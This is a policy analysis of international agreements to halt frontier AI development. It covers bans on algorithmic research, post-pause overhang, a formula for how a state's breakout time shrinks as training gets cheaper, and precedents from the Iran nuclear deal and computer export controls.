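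Existing AI systems could still temporarily speed up research, and inspectors would find this hard to detect. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an old one isn't doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they judged that existing systems did not obviously seem capable of contributing much. AI companies have since reported that their own systems speed up research, so this judgement may no longer hold. If an agreement starts later, the AI systems it leaves running will be more capable of doing research.

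### Banning research into better methods

Scher and colleagues don't rely on a halt alone to slow research. They cite the estimate of a threefold fall per year and argue that, if it continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They also worry that a sudden jump could undermine the agreement with little warning. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone produced roughly two years of progress, and another such design could do the same. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

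Their draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- methods for spreading training over many sites outside monitored facilities, or for getting around the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would decide which projects to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. States could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, or help others do it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

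Enforcement would focus on people. Each state would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. The United States and China would interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

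Scher and colleagues point to precedents for several of these measures. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment of its creation, even if a private citizen produced it. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center helped keep Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work. In their draft, Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who would lose their jobs.

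The most practical objection is that algorithm research is easy to hide. The draft lets people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, and half of the innovations on Barnett's list needed no more than eight H100s. Inspectors who count chips would not find such work. They would have to find the researchers, and a small team that never published might escape notice. Scher and colleagues reply that most researchers want legal, paid work, so a ban on funding and publication would have a large effect. That is plausible for universities and companies, but less so for a government that employs its own researchers in secret.

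The line between general and specialised research is also hard to draw. If a chemist finds a cheaper way to train a model of molecules, the same method may work for language models. Allowing such work would leave a gap in the ban, but forbidding it would restrict science that the draft is meant to protect. The international body could adjust the boundary over time, but then the rules might change while researchers were halfway through a project.

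A third objection concerns liberty, because governments would track scientists and forbid them to publish or teach what they know. In the United States, nobody has settled whether the government may impose secrecy on ideas that private citizens develop, because it dropped a 1979 case about the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but accept these restrictions because they see no other way to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. They answer the broader charge that their agreement could enable authoritarian rule by arguing that uncontrolled AI development carries a far greater risk of it.

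Forethought also argues that a research ban would probably be ineffective if training runs kept growing, because larger runs make good ideas easier to recognise. For example, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. A research ban is therefore most likely to work alongside a cap on training runs, which is also when Forethought thinks it is least needed.

The case for the ban is still fairly strong if the aim is to preserve a fixed limit for decades. Barnett's results suggest that a cap leaves much research possible, and he argues for combining caps with legal restrictions. But a ban on new ideas doesn't affect published methods that states haven't yet used or weights that developers have already released.

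### Does rapid catch-up follow a halt?

Critics of a pause often argue that it would only postpone progress. Chips would keep getting better and more numerous, so developers could suddenly train much larger models when the pause ended. Researchers call this potential for a sudden jump an *overhang*. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* measures it by how much developers could increase training compute if the limit were lifted. A hundredfold increase would be an overhang of two orders of magnitude.

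AI Impacts expects the effect of a pause to lie between the two simple views in dispute. In one, developers quickly return to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate, and a five-year pause leaves them five years behind for good. One way to frame the question is to ask how much worse a model of GPT-4's size would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the methods of the time.

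Progress may not recover fully after a pause. Developers learn from each large run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if the same team did one of 10^27 a year earlier. Progress also brings in revenue, investment and talented staff, which help produce further progress. A pause interrupts both processes. Based on the MIT results, developers kept from large runs may also fail to recognise the methods that work best at that scale.

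There is little historical evidence for rapid catch-up either. AI Impacts' separate post *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* finds no examples. The closest match was the land speed record, which made little progress from 1939 to 1963 and then rose rapidly when drivers fitted jet engines developed for aircraft, though it did not quite return to its earlier trend. But few important technologies have gone through a long pause imposed from outside while their main input kept improving, so the absence of examples is weak evidence.

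The size of the overhang depends on what happens to chips during a pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats hardware progress as a response to demand from leading AI laboratories, which would mean that a pause also slows the growth of the overhang. A commenter there objected that people would still want chips to run existing models and for uses outside AI. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban research into better AI chips but allow factories to keep making monitored ones, so it would limit improvements in each chip while the total stock could still grow.

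If a government repeals the limit overnight, developers can use the whole overhang at once. AI Impacts suggests raising a ceiling gradually instead of letting it expire on a fixed date. If a state breaks out of an agreement, the other parties can't control the timing, since that state will use whatever chips and methods it has as fast as it can.

The two pictures also apply to different goals. To go beyond the old frontier, a state would have to learn things nobody knew when the halt began, and it would probably make up only part of the lost time. To rebuild a capability it had reached before signing, it could use its old code, records and training data, if it had kept them and could bring back the people who understood them. The necessary discoveries would already have been made, and every improvement in chips or methods since then would make the work cheaper.

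## How does the time a state needs to break out shrink?

A state that decides to leave or break an agreement not to build frontier AI still has to gather chips and staff, train the model and test it. *Breakout time* is the time from that decision until the state reaches the forbidden level of capability. Other states have at most that long to notice and respond. As the cost of reaching the forbidden level falls, they have less time, even if nobody has broken a rule.

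### A formula for breakout time

For a capability that somebody has already built, breakout time has two parts:

B(t) = D + C / (S × g^t)

Here t is the number of years from signing to the decision to break out. C is the training compute needed at signing to reach the forbidden level, S is the FLOP per second that the state's chips deliver in practice, and g is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. The fraction gives the length of the training run. D is the time spent on work that extra chips and more efficient training methods don't speed up, such as hiring staff, preparing data and testing the model.

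Suppose reaching the forbidden level takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP at signing, which is Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4. The state has 10,000 H100-equivalents, each delivering 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed. Together they deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so the run takes 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about 1,450 days. The table shows how the run shortens at three of the rates discussed earlier. The slowest counts only improvements that save the same share of compute at every scale (0.09 log points a year), 3× is the familiar rate for pre-training, and 10× is the central estimate for catch-up progress.

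| Years since signing | Run at 1.09× a year | Run at 3× a year | Run at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,450 days | 1,450 days | 1,450 days |
| 1 | 1,320 days | 480 days | 145 days |
| 2 | 1,210 days | 160 days | 14 days |
| 3 | 1,100 days | 54 days | 1.4 days |

The slowest rate probably underestimates the decline for a run this large, because it leaves out scale-dependent methods. The fastest rate may overestimate it if the agreement also slows research. In the earlier example of such a slowdown, the compute needed fell 20-fold in three years instead of 1,000-fold, so the run would then take 73 days.

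The breakout time estimated at signing also overstates how long a patient state would need. If others keep publishing better methods, the state can finish earlier by starting later. If methods improve 3× a year, its fastest option is to wait 16 months and then train for 11, finishing after 27 months instead of 48. At 10× a year, it would finish after 17. In general, waiting helps whenever a run started now would take longer than 1/ln(g) years, where g is the yearly improvement factor. That threshold is 11 months at 3× and about five at 10×. The state need not break any rule while it waits, so inspectors may have nothing to find until it starts training.

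### Added chips and hidden chips

If the number of chips grows by a factor of s each year, the run shortens by a factor of g × s each year instead of g. For example, if the state doubles its chips every year and methods improve 3× a year, then after three years the run takes about a week, instead of the 54 days it would take with a fixed number of chips.

Which chips count towards S depends on how the state breaks out. If it breaks out openly, it can expel the inspectors and use every data centre on its territory. If it does so secretly, it can use only chips that inspectors don't know about or can't monitor properly.

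For a large power, an open breakout may hardly depend on compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. At the speed assumed above, all of China's chips together could perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a week. The smuggled chips alone would take about three weeks, but only if they could all work on the same run.

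Inspectors would find most of these chips under a strict agreement, but perhaps not all. Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China locate their chips and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan's designers estimate that they could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly from manufacturers' customer records. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier chips, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000. If one state held them all and each worked as fast as an H100, the run would take 48 days at signing. That is a worst case, but the state in the worked example needs only 10,000 hidden chips, or one in every 2,000 worldwide.

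The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored has 16 H100-equivalents and cost about $500,000 in 2025. At signing, it would need almost 2,500 years to complete the run. Three years later, it would need about 92 years if the compute required fell 3× a year, or two and a half years if it fell 10× a year. To assemble 10,000 chips from legal clusters, the state would have to make 625 clusters work together without attracting attention.

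### The time that compute does not shorten

Breakout time cannot fall below D. Suppose, for illustration, that D is 180 days. Breakout then takes about 1,630 days at signing. Three years later, it takes 234 days if methods improve 3× a year and 181 days if they improve 10× a year. The training run is much shorter at the faster rate, but total breakout time differs by less than two months. Once the run is short, further savings in compute hardly reduce breakout time, which depends mostly on how quickly people can prepare the run and use the result.

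If the state first has to build a data centre, construction can take up much of D. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that the fastest planned site drawing a gigawatt of power is due to take twelve. A state that keeps its existing centres avoids this delay. Better methods can shorten it for other states, because they allow a smaller run, which needs a smaller building. D therefore depends partly on falling costs, although it is fixed in the formula.

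AI agents can also reduce D by doing some of the staff's work, such as writing programs, preparing data and running tests. If agents do half of the 180 days' work ten times as fast and can't help with the rest, D falls to 99 days. Even if they did their half instantly, D would still be 90 days, so most of the remaining time goes to tasks they can't speed up. These might include installing equipment, recruiting people with experience of large runs, and running tests that take a fixed amount of time.

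A long agreement could also increase D. Experienced researchers would retire or move into other fields, and companies might lose old code and records. But a government that wanted to preserve its ability to break out could keep a small team working on permitted projects. Whether D rises or falls overall depends on whether agents improve faster than human expertise fades, and nobody has measured this for a state under an agreement.

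### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the state succeeds on its first attempt. If two 54-day runs fail and the third works, training takes 162 days. When a run takes 1.4 days, the two failures add less than three days of computing, though the state's engineers still need time to find out what went wrong.

C covers only the final training run, and some developers use much more compute for experiments. If the experiments take four times as much compute as the final run, the whole project needs five times C. Breakout time still shrinks to any given length, but about 18 months later at 3× a year and a little over eight months later at 10×.

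The example's value of g also depends on the state getting new methods from other people's research, without doing its own. If the next important method needs large experiments that the agreement forbids, g may fall towards one, and the table's later rows won't apply. The breakout time for a capability beyond the old frontier is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows C or whether current methods can reach that capability.

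Finally, the formula doesn't estimate the chance of detection. A year of breakout time helps other states only if they discover the project early enough to stop it or restart their own before the year ends. If detection takes eight months and a response takes five, a year isn't enough.

### Estimates from less than a day to more than ten years

In Gan's pause model, the leader has to discover a secret breach and act before the follower reaches the frozen frontier. This response window shrinks from 12 months to 8.6 in the first year of compliance, so inspectors who took ten months to discover a breach would be in time at the start but too late a year later.

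A shorter window also makes inspection more expensive. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of being caught within the window is enough to deter the follower, since it would then lose much of what it hoped to gain. To maintain that chance after two years, inspectors have to discover breaches at about twice the original rate. By month 19, the necessary inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

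But if the chance of discovery is 32%, a follower that tries anyway succeeds 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing the follower's chance of success to 10% takes six times as much monitoring at the start, over three times what the countries in the example would be willing to pay for. An agreement that must prevent a breakout is therefore much harder to sustain than one that only has to make a breakout unattractive.

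The window also depends on how similar the countries are. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, the window starts at only 4.4 months. In the model, the window shrinks only because the countries add chips. Better methods would shorten it further if they leaked to the follower during the pause.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives much shorter times for a state that tries to go beyond the frontier. Under Plan A, the two powers pause software progress around 2030 but keep building chips. Forethought calculates that total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI so quickly that each gain speeds up the next. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes this process about five times faster. An explosion that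 would have taken a year without the added chips would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

With so little time, even a few days' delay in detection or response could let a state break out. Plan A proposes placing each country's data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would quickly order an attack, because it would lose its own data centres in return. The country that broke the deal might also have copied its new models elsewhere before the attack.

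At the other extreme, in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents takes more than ten years to reach superintelligence. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips could repeat the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 29 days, so the project spends most of the decade working out how to build something new with far less compute than legal developers have.

These estimates don't contradict each other, because they concern different breakouts. The one-day case assumes a huge stock of declared chips and AI that can take over research, while the ten-year case assumes the state has only hidden chips. Neither measures how long a state would need to rebuild a known capability. The worked example comes closer to that, but its answer depends on assumed values for S and D.

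### A limit set by breakout time

In September 2026, shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, an advocate of a pause proposed using breakout time to set the limits in an agreement. The agreement would permit only models and chip stocks that would leave a skilled, well-funded team at least two to three years away from building gravely dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. The idea comes from the Iran nuclear agreement, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb.

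The target of two to three years includes a margin for error, because the advocate wants to be confident that slow institutions will have at least one year to react. If the estimate is three times too high, a three-year target still leaves one year, while a one-year target would leave four months.

The proposal also accounts for AI that helps to build its successors. With that help, the last fifth of the way to dangerous AI may take less time than the fifth before it, so a model that is safe to use may still be too close to a dangerous one. A limit based on breakout time would forbid such a model, which a limit set just below the danger point would permit.

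Overseers could tighten the limit at any time. If a better training method leaked, they could order developers to delete the strongest permitted models, or they could lower the number of chips anyone may hold. The two measures can substitute for each other. In the advocate's example, permitting OpenAI's GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as permitting Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many.

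Deleting models can lengthen breakout time only so far, because anyone may have copies of the released ones. The advocate thinks fully autonomous self-improvement is one to two years away at the current pace, and that open models trail the best closed ones by six to eight months. On those figures, the best open model is about 18 to 32 months from the danger point. Even deleting every better model might therefore leave breakout time below the two-year minimum. Developers who had already built the deleted models would probably regain the old frontier faster than they first reached it, so the actual breakout time would be shorter.

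### Cutting chips to lengthen breakout time

The rest of the time has to come from limiting the state's chips, which lengthens the training run. Suppose the target is two years and D is six months, so the run has to take at least 18 months. If the forbidden level takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the state may keep about 26,000 H100-equivalents at signing. Three years later, it may keep 980 if methods improve 3× a year, or 26 if they improve 10× a year. These allowances are too high if the state can wait for better methods before it starts training. If methods improve 10× a year, a state that waits could keep only about 7,800 chips at signing.

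With about 2 million H100-equivalents, China would have to give up nearly 99% of its compute on the first day. It could keep all of it only if reaching the forbidden level took about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, or 75 times the estimate for Grok 4. Nobody has built the dangerous systems in the September proposal, so they may or may not need that much.

The cuts would also affect permitted uses of AI, though better methods could offset part of the loss. If the compute needed to run a model of fixed capability falls 3× a year, a state that is free to adopt the more efficient models can serve the same number of users with a third of the chips. If training efficiency also improves 3× a year, annual cuts can keep breakout time constant without reducing service. If it improves 10× a year, the state has to give up 90% of its chips each year and can provide only about 30% as much service as the year before. After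 three years, less than 3% of the original service would remain.

Deep cuts also make hidden chips matter more. A secret cluster of 10,000 chips equals 0.5% of a declared stock of 2 million, but more than a third of an allowance of 26,000. Cheating therefore gives a larger advantage as the legal stock shrinks, unless inspectors get better at finding hidden chips.

A ban on adding chips would be less drastic. Forethought leans towards starting with limits on new hardware while allowing slow, supervised progress in software. It argues that governments can add chips later if they need them, but would find it hard to destroy data centres and factories that had become valuable. The drawback is that new methods can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can. In the formula, holding S constant stops one of the causes of shrinking breakout time, but breakout time still falls as g^t grows.

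### Can anyone measure breakout time?

Inspectors can weigh a stock of enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent that they can measure as directly. They can count declared chips but have to estimate hidden ones, and the 90% interval for chips smuggled into China spans more than a factor of five. The rate of progress in methods is even less certain. Epoch AI's interval is 2× to 50× a year, so after three years the training run in the worked example could take anywhere from 181 days to 17 minutes.

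The total is less uncertain if D is known. With D at 180 days, the same range of rates gives a breakout time between 180 and 361 days. Overseers worried about a breakout several years after signing would therefore learn more from studying the preparation than from refining their estimate of g. They could give a supervised team the permitted chips and models and time how long it takes to rebuild an older capability below the limit. The exercise would show practical delays that a calculation misses. But it would also train people in the skills the agreement tries to keep scarce, and a secret state team might be faster than the supervised one.

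Breakout time can therefore be a planning target, but it is too uncertain to be the legal limit. Inspectors can establish that a state has more chips than it may keep or runs a forbidden model, but not that it is 23 months from dangerous AI instead of 24. Each party would also have a reason to favour the estimate that restricted it least, so an agreement would need rules for who makes the estimate and what cuts follow from it. The September proposal calls for an authority that can tighten the limits, but doesn't specify how that authority would calculate breakout time.

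A notice period can give other states some extra warning when a state leaves a treaty legally. Finke recommends four months, based on the fastest data-centre construction, so that signatories can leave soon enough to stay ahead of an outsider that has acquired the chips for a training run at the limit. *Article XV* of the draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires 12 months. If breakout takes six months once the state is free to act, other states would have ten months' warning under Finke's proposal and 18 under *Article XV*. As training gets cheaper, the notice period makes up a growing share of that warning, but a state that cheats gives no notice.

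The draft treaty also requires the leaving state to spend those 12 months helping inspectors certify that it won't be able to build dangerous AI afterwards. Inspectors could remove its known chips and close its data centres. They would struggle more to certify that it had no hidden chips or copies of model weights, and they couldn't take away what its researchers had learned.

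## What happened when earlier controls met cheaper technology?

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set its limits by breakout time, knowing that Iran's enrichment machines would improve. The United States faced a similar problem in the 1990s with its export limits on powerful computers. Its January 2025 rule on AI model weights allowed in advance for improving technology. In all three cases, officials either loosened the limit or planned to.

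### How the Iran agreement bought a year

Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5%, and nuclear weapons use about 90%. Iran raises the share with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. In Iran's case, breakout time usually means the time it would take to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one bomb. Roughly,

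breakout time = enrichment work still to do / enrichment work the machines do per year

Specialists measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). More or better centrifuges do more of this work each year, and a stock of partly enriched uranium leaves less to do. Before the agreement, the Washington Institute estimated that with all 18,000 of Iran's first-generation IR-1 centrifuges running, breakout would take about three months from natural uranium but only four to six weeks from uranium enriched to 3.5%. Adding 1,000 of the better IR-2m centrifuges would cut either time by a third.

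A state that has enriched uranium to 20% has already done about 90% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

Before the agreement, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that American negotiators had instructions to extend it to a year and keep it there for a decade or more. They did so by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. Iran went from 19,000 centrifuges to 5,060 enriching uranium, all IR-1s, and from 12,000 kilograms of enriched uranium to 300, enriched to no more than 3.67%. Albright and Burkhard (2020) calculate in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* that one bomb takes about 1,250 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.5%. With only 300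 kilograms, Iran would have had to start much of the work from natural uranium.

A former White House official later wrote that the year was meant to give other countries time to respond. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the one-year figure also helped in "selling it politically" (*Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026).

But it depended on an assumption about which centrifuges Iran would reinstall. Under the agreement, Iran put about 1,000 IR-2ms into monitored storage. Albright and Burkhard get a breakout time of 12.4 months if Iran reinstalls only stored IR-1s, but seven to eight months if it also reinstalls the IR-2ms. The amount of uranium is the same in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the better centrifuges.

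### Why the year was due to shrink

The UN Security Council's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) contains the agreement's full text, in which the limits end at different times:

| Limit or duty | Duration |
|---|---|
| At most 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium | 10 years |
| Tests of advanced centrifuges with uranium only on four listed types, without accumulating enriched uranium | 10 years |
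| Approval by a joint commission before Iran tests a prototype of a new type | 10 years |
| At most 300 kg of enriched uranium, at no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
| Enrichment only at the Natanz site | 15 years |
| Monitoring of key centrifuge parts | 20 years |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

The limits on machines therefore loosen five years before the limit on stock. The parties kept Iran's plan for those five years secret, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quotes it at length. In years 11 to 13, Iran would replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s, each able to do almost four times as much work, and add two groups of still more advanced machines. Iran would have fewer centrifuges, but their total output would rise from about 5,000 SWU a year to about 14,600.

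With the stock still capped at 300 kilograms, tripling output cuts breakout time from 12 months to four. The institute warns that this simple scaling may underestimate the time. The estimate also depends on the most advanced machine, which had not yet enriched any uranium, working as designed.

The plan included one rule for better technology. If inspectors found that an IR-4 did 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could install 3,500. If it did 5 or more, Iran could install only 2,500, so the total came to about 12,500 SWU either way. The parties would adjust the number every eight months if measured performance changed. But the scale stopped at 5 SWU. As the institute points out, 2,500 machines that each did 6 SWU would reach 15,000, which gave Iran a reason to make them spin faster.

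In an April interview with NPR (2015), Barack Obama acknowledged that by years 13 to 15 advanced centrifuges could have shrunk breakout time "almost down to zero". In August, according to TheBlaze's *Obama* (2015), he described breakout time after year 15 as "a matter of months", roughly what it was before the agreement. He defended the agreement by arguing that it gave at least a year's warning for more than a decade. He also argued that by the end inspectors would know far more about Iran's programme, and a future president would still be free to act.

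Iran promised to keep its enrichment capacity low only for a limited time, and the expiry dates were part of what it got in return. The agreement describes a "gradual evolution" towards a commercial enrichment programme, with Iran eventually treated like any other country that has renounced nuclear weapons.

### Stocks and machines after 2018

The planned loosening was never properly tested, because the United States left in May 2018 and inspectors found Iran exceeding the agreement's limits from July 2019. The first four estimates below come from Albright and Burkhard, and the last two come from US officials.

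| Date | Situation | Time to make enough uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Before January 2016 | Over 18,000 IR-1s and a large stock | 2.2 months |
| January 2016 | Limits in force, IR-2ms left in storage | 12.4 months |
| January 2016 | Limits in force, IR-2ms brought back | 7–8 months |
| February 2020 | Larger stock, IR-2ms brought back | 3.1–4.6 months |
| March 2022 | Much larger and more enriched stock, more advanced machines | As little as one week |
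| May 2025 | As in 2022 | Probably less than one week |

The third and fourth rows assume similar machines, so comparing them roughly shows the effect of stock. Between those dates, Iran's usable stock grew from 300 to about 1,100 kilograms, much of it probably enriched to 4.5%, and breakout time fell by about half. The larger stock may not explain the whole fall, because Iran was also running about 1,000 more IR-1s by mid-2020. Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, which left little further enrichment needed to reach weapons grade.

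Better centrifuges would shorten Iran's breakout time even if its uranium stock were back at the 2015 limit. State Department officials said that a return to the agreement would have produced a breakout time of less than a year, because Iran had learned to run more sophisticated centrifuges. *Coming Up Short*, a blog analysis, estimates four to five months, assuming Iran could install 6,000 SWU of capacity a month.

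If that is right, better machines and experience running them cut breakout time from 12 months to between four and five months, and the larger stock then cut it to about a week. The stock shortened it by a factor of roughly 20, compared with less than three for the machines and experience.

The effect of the centrifuges is harder to reverse than that of the excess uranium, which Iran could dilute or ship abroad. If Iran had quickly done so and dismantled its extra centrifuges, it could have restored the 12 months, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *Iran's Nuclear Progress*. But the longer Iran continued, the more it learned, and nobody could take that knowledge away. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Recent Irreversible Nuclear Advances* lists producing and operating advanced centrifuges among the gains that Iran would keep. Restoring the 12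 months would then have required tighter limits than those of 2015, and the parties never agreed on any.

Better centrifuges also make a secret plant smaller. Albright and Burkhard estimate that 3,000 hidden IR-2ms, supplied with uranium enriched elsewhere, could produce enough uranium for a bomb in about three months. Matching their output would take 11,000 to 12,000 IR-1s. The one-year figure doesn't account for a secret plant because it assumed that Iran would use its declared ones, although the US government long thought Iran more likely to use hidden ones.

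Bombing did not end Iran's ability to build a nuclear weapon either. Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and fought a second war with Iran in 2026. Slattery, Landay and Banco (2026), in *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say*, report that the American estimate of the time Iran would need rose from nine months to a year after the first strikes and did not change after the second war. That estimate covers building a complete weapon, so it isn't comparable with the table.

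In November 2026, inspectors could also no longer verify the location or state of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or find some 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Without that information, outsiders can't calculate breakout time with any confidence.

### Export limits on powerful computers

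In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to many countries, because the machines could help design weapons or break codes. Officials measured a computer's power in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, they sorted countries into four groups. The table shows how powerful a computer could be before a company needed a licence to sell it to the third group, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

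| Date of announcement or start | Civilian buyers | Military buyers | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Concentrate on machines that matter for security and that the government can still control |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Ordinary business computers were about to pass the old limits |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | Computers kept improving rapidly |
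| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Faster mass-market processors were coming |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Buyers could link smaller computers to get the same power |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Technology had advanced, and the old limit burdened exporters |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, with the entire increase coming after mid-1999. Congress had slowed the process in 1997 by requiring a 180-day wait before certain increases took effect. Processors improved every few months, so a new limit could be nearly out of date by the time it applied. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

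Raising the limit did not prevent a buyer from combining many computers that each fell below it. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a measure that better distinguished specialised high-end systems from collections of ordinary processors.

A computer of 7,000 MTOPS was as useful for designing a weapon in 2002 as in 1996, but officials stopped controlling it because they could no longer keep it from anyone. Congress's auditors complained that successive administrations had not properly examined what other countries' armed forces could do with the faster machines.

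### The 2025 rule on model weights

A week before Joe Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it dealt with chips, but it also created the first American licence requirement for exporting model weights. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, except those with open weights.

The threshold was to move up with the best open-weight models, since requiring a licence would make little sense for a closed model no better than what foreign buyers could download free. The computer limits had needed a new decision each time ordinary machines caught up, whereas this rule provided for increases from the start.

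That was never tested, because in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced plans to rescind it. The administration objected that the rule burdened American companies and gave friendly countries second-class status.

Officials would have struggled to make this adjustment if they had tracked only the training compute of open models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model, took about a seventeenth of the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations. Officials who waited for an open model to pass that threshold would still have been restricting Grok 4's weights in 2026, even though Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher. To avoid this, they would have had to compare what the models could do.

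The fixed threshold would also have let more models through as methods improved. If the computation needed fell tenfold each year, a closed model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take 3 × 10^25 a year later, and its developer could export it without a licence.

### Why export limits retreat and a renunciation can't

Export controls usually protect a lead. Once a rival can make a machine or buy it elsewhere, refusing to sell it loses the exporter sales and hardly affects the rival. It then makes sense to raise the limit so that the controls cover only machines the rival still can't get.

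When ordinary computers exceed an export limit, officials can raise the limit. The parties to a renunciation can't do the same without abandoning their promise, because each state has promised not to have a certain capability, however cheap or common it becomes. To keep the capability out of reach as it gets cheaper, they have to lower the amount of compute that each state may use.

Governments do sometimes tighten export limits. In 2023 the United States extended its controls on AI chips for China after Nvidia designed products that fell just below the 2022 limits. But that change closed a gap in a recent rule, and American companies lost only sales.

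The Iran agreement falls somewhere between the other two cases. It held Iran's capacity down for a decade, as a renunciation would, and then allowed it to grow. Of the three cases, it came closest to a limit that tightens as technology improves, because it allowed Iran fewer machines if they performed better. Even so, total output would have roughly tripled while that rule applied. None of the cases offers a precedent for a limit that parties lower every year.

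### Where uranium is a poor guide to AI

The work needed to enrich a bomb's worth of natural uranium does not fall from year to year. Iran could shorten its breakout time only by adding machines, improving them or building up a stock of enriched uranium, and inspectors could monitor all of this at declared sites. In AI, better methods reduce the work needed for a given capability, even if they come from another country and the state does nothing an inspector could notice.

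AI also changes much faster than enrichment. Under Iran's plan, enrichment output would have grown by about 28% in the eight months between adjustments. At the central estimate of tenfold a year, the compute needed for a fixed AI capability falls by a factor of 4.6 in the same time.

A set of model weights is AI's closest equivalent to a stock of enriched uranium, since both preserve work already done. The nuclear agreement required Iran to sell or dilute its excess uranium, and inspectors could check what was left. They would have no comparable way to check that a state had kept no copy of its weights.

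Negotiators in 2015 could also calculate how much uranium a bomb takes and how long a given set of centrifuges would need to enrich that much. But nobody knows how much compute it takes to build an AI system dangerous enough to justify a treaty.

American intelligence estimated in 2015 that Iran would need about a year to turn enough enriched uranium into a weapon, though it could work on the other steps while it enriched. A trained AI model still needs testing and chips to run on, but it is much closer to being usable than enriched uranium is.

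A state would also give up more by cutting back AI data centres than Iran would by cutting back enrichment, because data centres do useful work. The Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran's enrichment programme had almost no hope of ever paying for itself, since Iran could buy fuel abroad.

Finally, the 2015 agreement restricted only one country, which the other powers could threaten with sanctions. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the two states with the most to give up would have to enforce the limits on each other.

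## How far and how often must an agreement lower its thresholds?

To keep forbidding the same capability, an agreement has to lower its compute threshold as fast as the compute needed for that capability falls. If better methods cut the compute needed to a tenth in a year, the threshold has to drop to a tenth too. But below some size of training run, inspectors can no longer find the facilities that might break the rule, and the rule starts to restrict ordinary research and business, so the threshold can't keep falling indefinitely.

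### How fast the limit has to fall

Suppose the threshold is T0 at signing and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, the threshold has to be

T(t) = T0 / g^t

It reaches a lower level M after ln(T0/M) / ln(g) years.

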